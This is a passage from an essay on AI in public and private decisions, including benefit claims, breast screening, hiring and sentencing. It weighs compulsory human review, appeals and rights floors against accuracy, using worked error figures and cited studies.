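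Not everyone who wants human decisions would defend them if they were less accurate. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, but wants the public to set the boundaries. She accepts that a society might reasonably choose AI for some of these decisions, provided it is honest about what it gives up.

Weighing allows for that kind of compromise. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that extra procedure for people who probably don't qualify may "come out of the pockets of the deserving", because a welfare budget is limited. But weighing requires deciding how much one value is worth in terms of another, and the conclusion can change whenever the system is upgraded. In the running case, a caseworker's attention has to be worth about a hundredth of the harm of a wrong decision to justify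 compulsory review. With the improved system, review would add about 2,630 errors, and that threshold would rise to about a thirty-eighth.

Weighing also tends to focus on typical people. The Court thought that disability claimants usually needed their payments less than welfare recipients did. That may have been true of most claimants, but Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family reportedly lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

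A floor guarantees each person a minimum that better average results cannot override. In *Mathews*, the Court took some form of hearing as the minimum and weighed costs only in deciding what to require beyond it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient for a public agency, which must also give reasons, let people participate and allow review. According to *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), the floor would still be needed with better systems, because explanations and appeals also reveal who has authority and what they have assumed. A system could classify every claimant correctly under a rule that none of them had a chance to challenge.

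A floor's weakness is that it depends on which requirements are listed. If the list is too short, the agency can satisfy it with a vague letter and an appeal clerk who cannot change anything. If it is too long, it becomes a set of process limits, with all their drawbacks. Above the floor, only accuracy counts, so if phone calls to claimants were not on the list, the agency would have to end 50,000 of them to prevent a single error. An agency could avoid that by weighing accuracy against other considerations above the floor, as the Supreme Court does.

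### What compulsory review costs, and who pays

Compulsory review raises a claimant's risk of a wrong decision from 6 to 7 per cent. For a claimant who qualifies, the risk of wrongful refusal rises from 8 to 9 per cent. If a wrongful refusal does $20,000 of harm, the extra percentage point does an average of $200 of harm to each qualifying claimant, or $10 million across all 50,000. Reading every claim properly would take about 23 caseworkers at $80,000 each, which would cost $1.8 million, or $18 a claim. The agency's budget would show this cost but not the much larger harm to claimants.

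Some claimants would pay $200 for a caseworker's attention, but compulsory review gives them no choice. Claimants who do not qualify lose nothing, because the extra errors in their cases wrongly award them benefits, which taxpayers fund. The managers and legislators who choose compulsory review bear almost none of the losses it causes.

A patient's preference for a human reader deserves much more weight than a parole board's preference for its own judgement over a more accurate system. Going by the Swedish breast-screening trial, a woman who refuses the AI adds nearly seven percentage points to the chance that screening will miss her cancer, if she has one. She may have reasons that nobody else finds convincing, but she is risking her own health. The parole board puts other people at risk, both the prisoners it detains needlessly and anyone harmed by those it should not have released.

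### Letting each person choose

An institution might avoid the conflict by letting everyone subject to a decision choose between a person and the system. This works fairly well for the patient, though even her choice affects others. AI cut the Swedish radiologists' reading work by about 44 per cent, so 100 women who refuse it take up as much of the radiologists' time as about 179 who accept it. Where radiologists are scarce, other patients wait longer as a result.

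Letting people choose human review works badly for parole. If the board can overrule the system only to release someone, every prisoner has reason to choose the board, and the people a parole violator might harm have no say.

Benefit claims fall between the two. Suppose caseworkers get 10 per cent of every kind of claim wrong. Choosing a caseworker over the system would then raise the risk of refusal from 8 to 10 per cent for a claimant who qualifies, and the chance of an award from 4 to 10 per cent for one who does not. People who do not qualify therefore have the most to gain from opting out. If 10,000 of them did so, the agency would make 600 more wrongful awards. Taxpayers would pay for these, though that may be acceptable to give people with rare illnesses a better decision.

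People also need to know what they are choosing between. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system rather than the people it affects. An agency could improve every caseworker's screen without telling claimants how each option performs for people with their illness.

### A different human role for each value

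Compulsory review relies on one caseworker's check of a file to serve every process value, but those values have different requirements. A hearing requires a listener who can still change the result, accountability requires an official who must explain the system's record to a tribunal or parliament, and legitimacy requires a law that authorises the procedure. Canada's directive adds public scrutiny by requiring departments to publish an impact assessment and the findings of a peer review before they launch a system.

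Contestability needs an appeal body that can reverse decisions, and compulsory human review can make appeals harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a human has the final say, the decision subject has to understand both the system's recommendation and how the human used it. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that a nominal reviewer may also take the decision outside some of the GDPR's safeguards.

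Dignity comes closest to requiring human involvement in each case, but only when the decision goes against the claimant. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on humanitarian aid, proposes that a system may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Under this rule, caseworkers at the benefits agency would check only proposed refusals, the arrangement that left 5,500 errors in the running case.

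An institution can combine these roles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people approve the system as a whole, monitor it as it runs, and decide individual cases only when they exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. At the agency, a senior official could approve the system, analysts could watch the daily refusal rate, and caseworkers could decide claims from people with rare illnesses. The roles make up for each other's weaknesses. People who must approve every case start rubber-stamping when there are too many, and people who look only at overall results are late to notice harm to individuals.

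### Four procedures for the benefits agency

The table compares the main options. Legitimacy has no column because it depends in every row on whether a law authorises the procedure.

| | Errors a year | Hearing | Contestability | Accountability | A person judges the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 10,000 | Only if they talk to claimants | Only with a separate appeal | Strong, if they have time | Always |
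| System alone | 6,000 | No | No | Only through the official in charge | Never |
| Compulsory review | 7,000 | Only if reviewers talk to claimants | Only with a separate appeal | Weak, if reviewers are rushed | Always, but perhaps briefly |
| System with human appeal | 4,660 | For those who appeal, if reviewers listen | Yes | The official for the system, the reviewer for the appeal | Only on appeal |

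All the error counts are invented. The first three are the example's starting assumptions. The figure for appeals also assumes that half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal but few of the others do, and that reviewers grant 80 per cent of sound appeals and 10 per cent of unsound ones.

Appeals could produce many more errors if cheap help from language models encouraged all 52,000 refused claimants to appeal. The same reviewers would then wrongly grant 4,800 appeals, and total errors would reach 7,600, more than under compulsory review. But only 800 of those errors would be wrongful refusals, compared with 4,500 under review. An agency that considered a wrongful refusal at least about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful award would still prefer appeals.

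Putting accuracy first therefore favours the system with appeals, as long as the reviewers are good enough. Setting a floor that includes an appeal favours it even if they are not. If a person must decide each claim, the agency has to choose between its caseworkers and compulsory review. Weighing the values also favours appeals, unless people place a very high value on having a caseworker look at their claim. Compulsory review makes 2,340 more errors than the system with appeals and gives 95,400 more people that attention, so it is better only if each of them values the attention at more than about a fortieth of the harm of a wrong decision.

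### Scans, job applications and sentences

The four ways disagree most about sentencing and least about reading scans:

| | Scan reading | Benefits | Hiring | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | Whoever reads scans best, person or program | System, with appeals if they cut errors | Formula, if it counts good applicants rejected | System for forecasts, but no count can fix the sentence |
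| Process limits | Program may read, but a doctor discusses treatment | A caseworker decides, at least for refusals | A person decides on each rejection | A judge decides |
| Weighing | Almost the same as accuracy first | System with appeals, for most values of attention | Program sifts and people interview finalists | A judge, unless the system prevents far more harm |
| Floor | Program reads, with a second reading on request | System with reasons and appeals | Program decides, with reasons and appeals | Hearing, reasons and appeal, and a judge only if the list includes one |

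Process matters little in reading a scan, so even most defenders of process limits could accept a program working without a radiologist if a trial showed that it did better that way. Process matters more in choosing a treatment, because the best option can depend on the patient's preferences. The Star's *AI can't answer this crucial question for patients* (2026) gives the example of a man with low-risk prostate cancer, who might choose surgery, radiation or careful monitoring depending partly on which side effects he could live with. A program could ask him, but until he answers, putting accuracy first can't settle the choice. Even then, patients may want a person there. Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?* that American adults were more likely to choose medical AI when it performed better and when a clinician was present.

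In hiring, the employer chooses the procedure, and many of the procedure's errors harm applicants. An employer loses money on a bad hire but may lose nothing by rejecting a good applicant if another fills the job. Employers will therefore tend to leave mistaken rejections out when they measure accuracy, so putting accuracy first protects applicants only if someone else makes employers count those rejections.

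Requiring a recruiter to make the final decision may not help. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those with a system that was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time, apparently because they made less effort. Reading 1,000 applications properly, at 20 minutes each, would also take one recruiter more than eight weeks. Under Buijsman's test, somebody must be able to explain the final decision without referring to an opaque system, so merely checking the system's outputs is not enough. A recruiter could pass that test by choosing among the finalists herself, but probably not by approving 950 rejections.

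A minimum requirement for human involvement could be that people review only suspicious rejections. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that checks each decision for signs that traits such as race or sex lowered the score, and can refer those rejections to a person before they become final. The applicant could learn how many points she lost and why, which would give her something specific to contest. But the tool only checks for bias, so an applicant rejected because the software misread her employment dates would still need an ordinary appeal.

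Sentencing is the hardest case for the view that accuracy should come first, because people disagree about what a correct sentence is. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, adds that even one conscientious person may not know. Cox argues that people who want whichever of human or machine makes the "better decision" assume that we know what "better" means, or that we can simply pick a definition when we don't.

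Suppose a legislature is 60 per cent confident that punishment should match the crime and 40 per cent confident that it should only prevent future crimes. A defendant who is no longer dangerous could get five years or two. If punishment should match the crime, two years is slightly too lenient, a wrong of one unit. If it should only prevent crime, five years needlessly takes three years of his life, a wrong of ten units. The expected wrong is 4 units (0.4 × 10) for the five-year sentence and 0.6 units (0.6 × 1) for the two-year sentence. A system that followed only the more likely theory would choose five years, because it would ignore how serious the wrong would be if that theory were false.

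Engineers could give the system both theories and the probabilities, but somebody would have to choose those numbers for every defendant. A language model could weigh the theories case by case, as a judge does, but then nobody with authority would have chosen how it weighed them.

Cox does not think this settles the matter in favour of human judges. Critics of machines often demand that the reasons given for a decision be the ones that produced it. A judge who compromises between two theories may write an opinion that defends the result under only one of them, and her reasons would then fail the same test. The case for a human judge is therefore stronger if it rests on legal authority, independence and the chance of mercy than on a promise of better explanations. Someone who accepts that case has to include a human judge in the floor of rights. If the floor contains only a hearing, reasons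 and an appeal, the choice of who passes the original sentence depends on accuracy, which there is no agreed way to measure.
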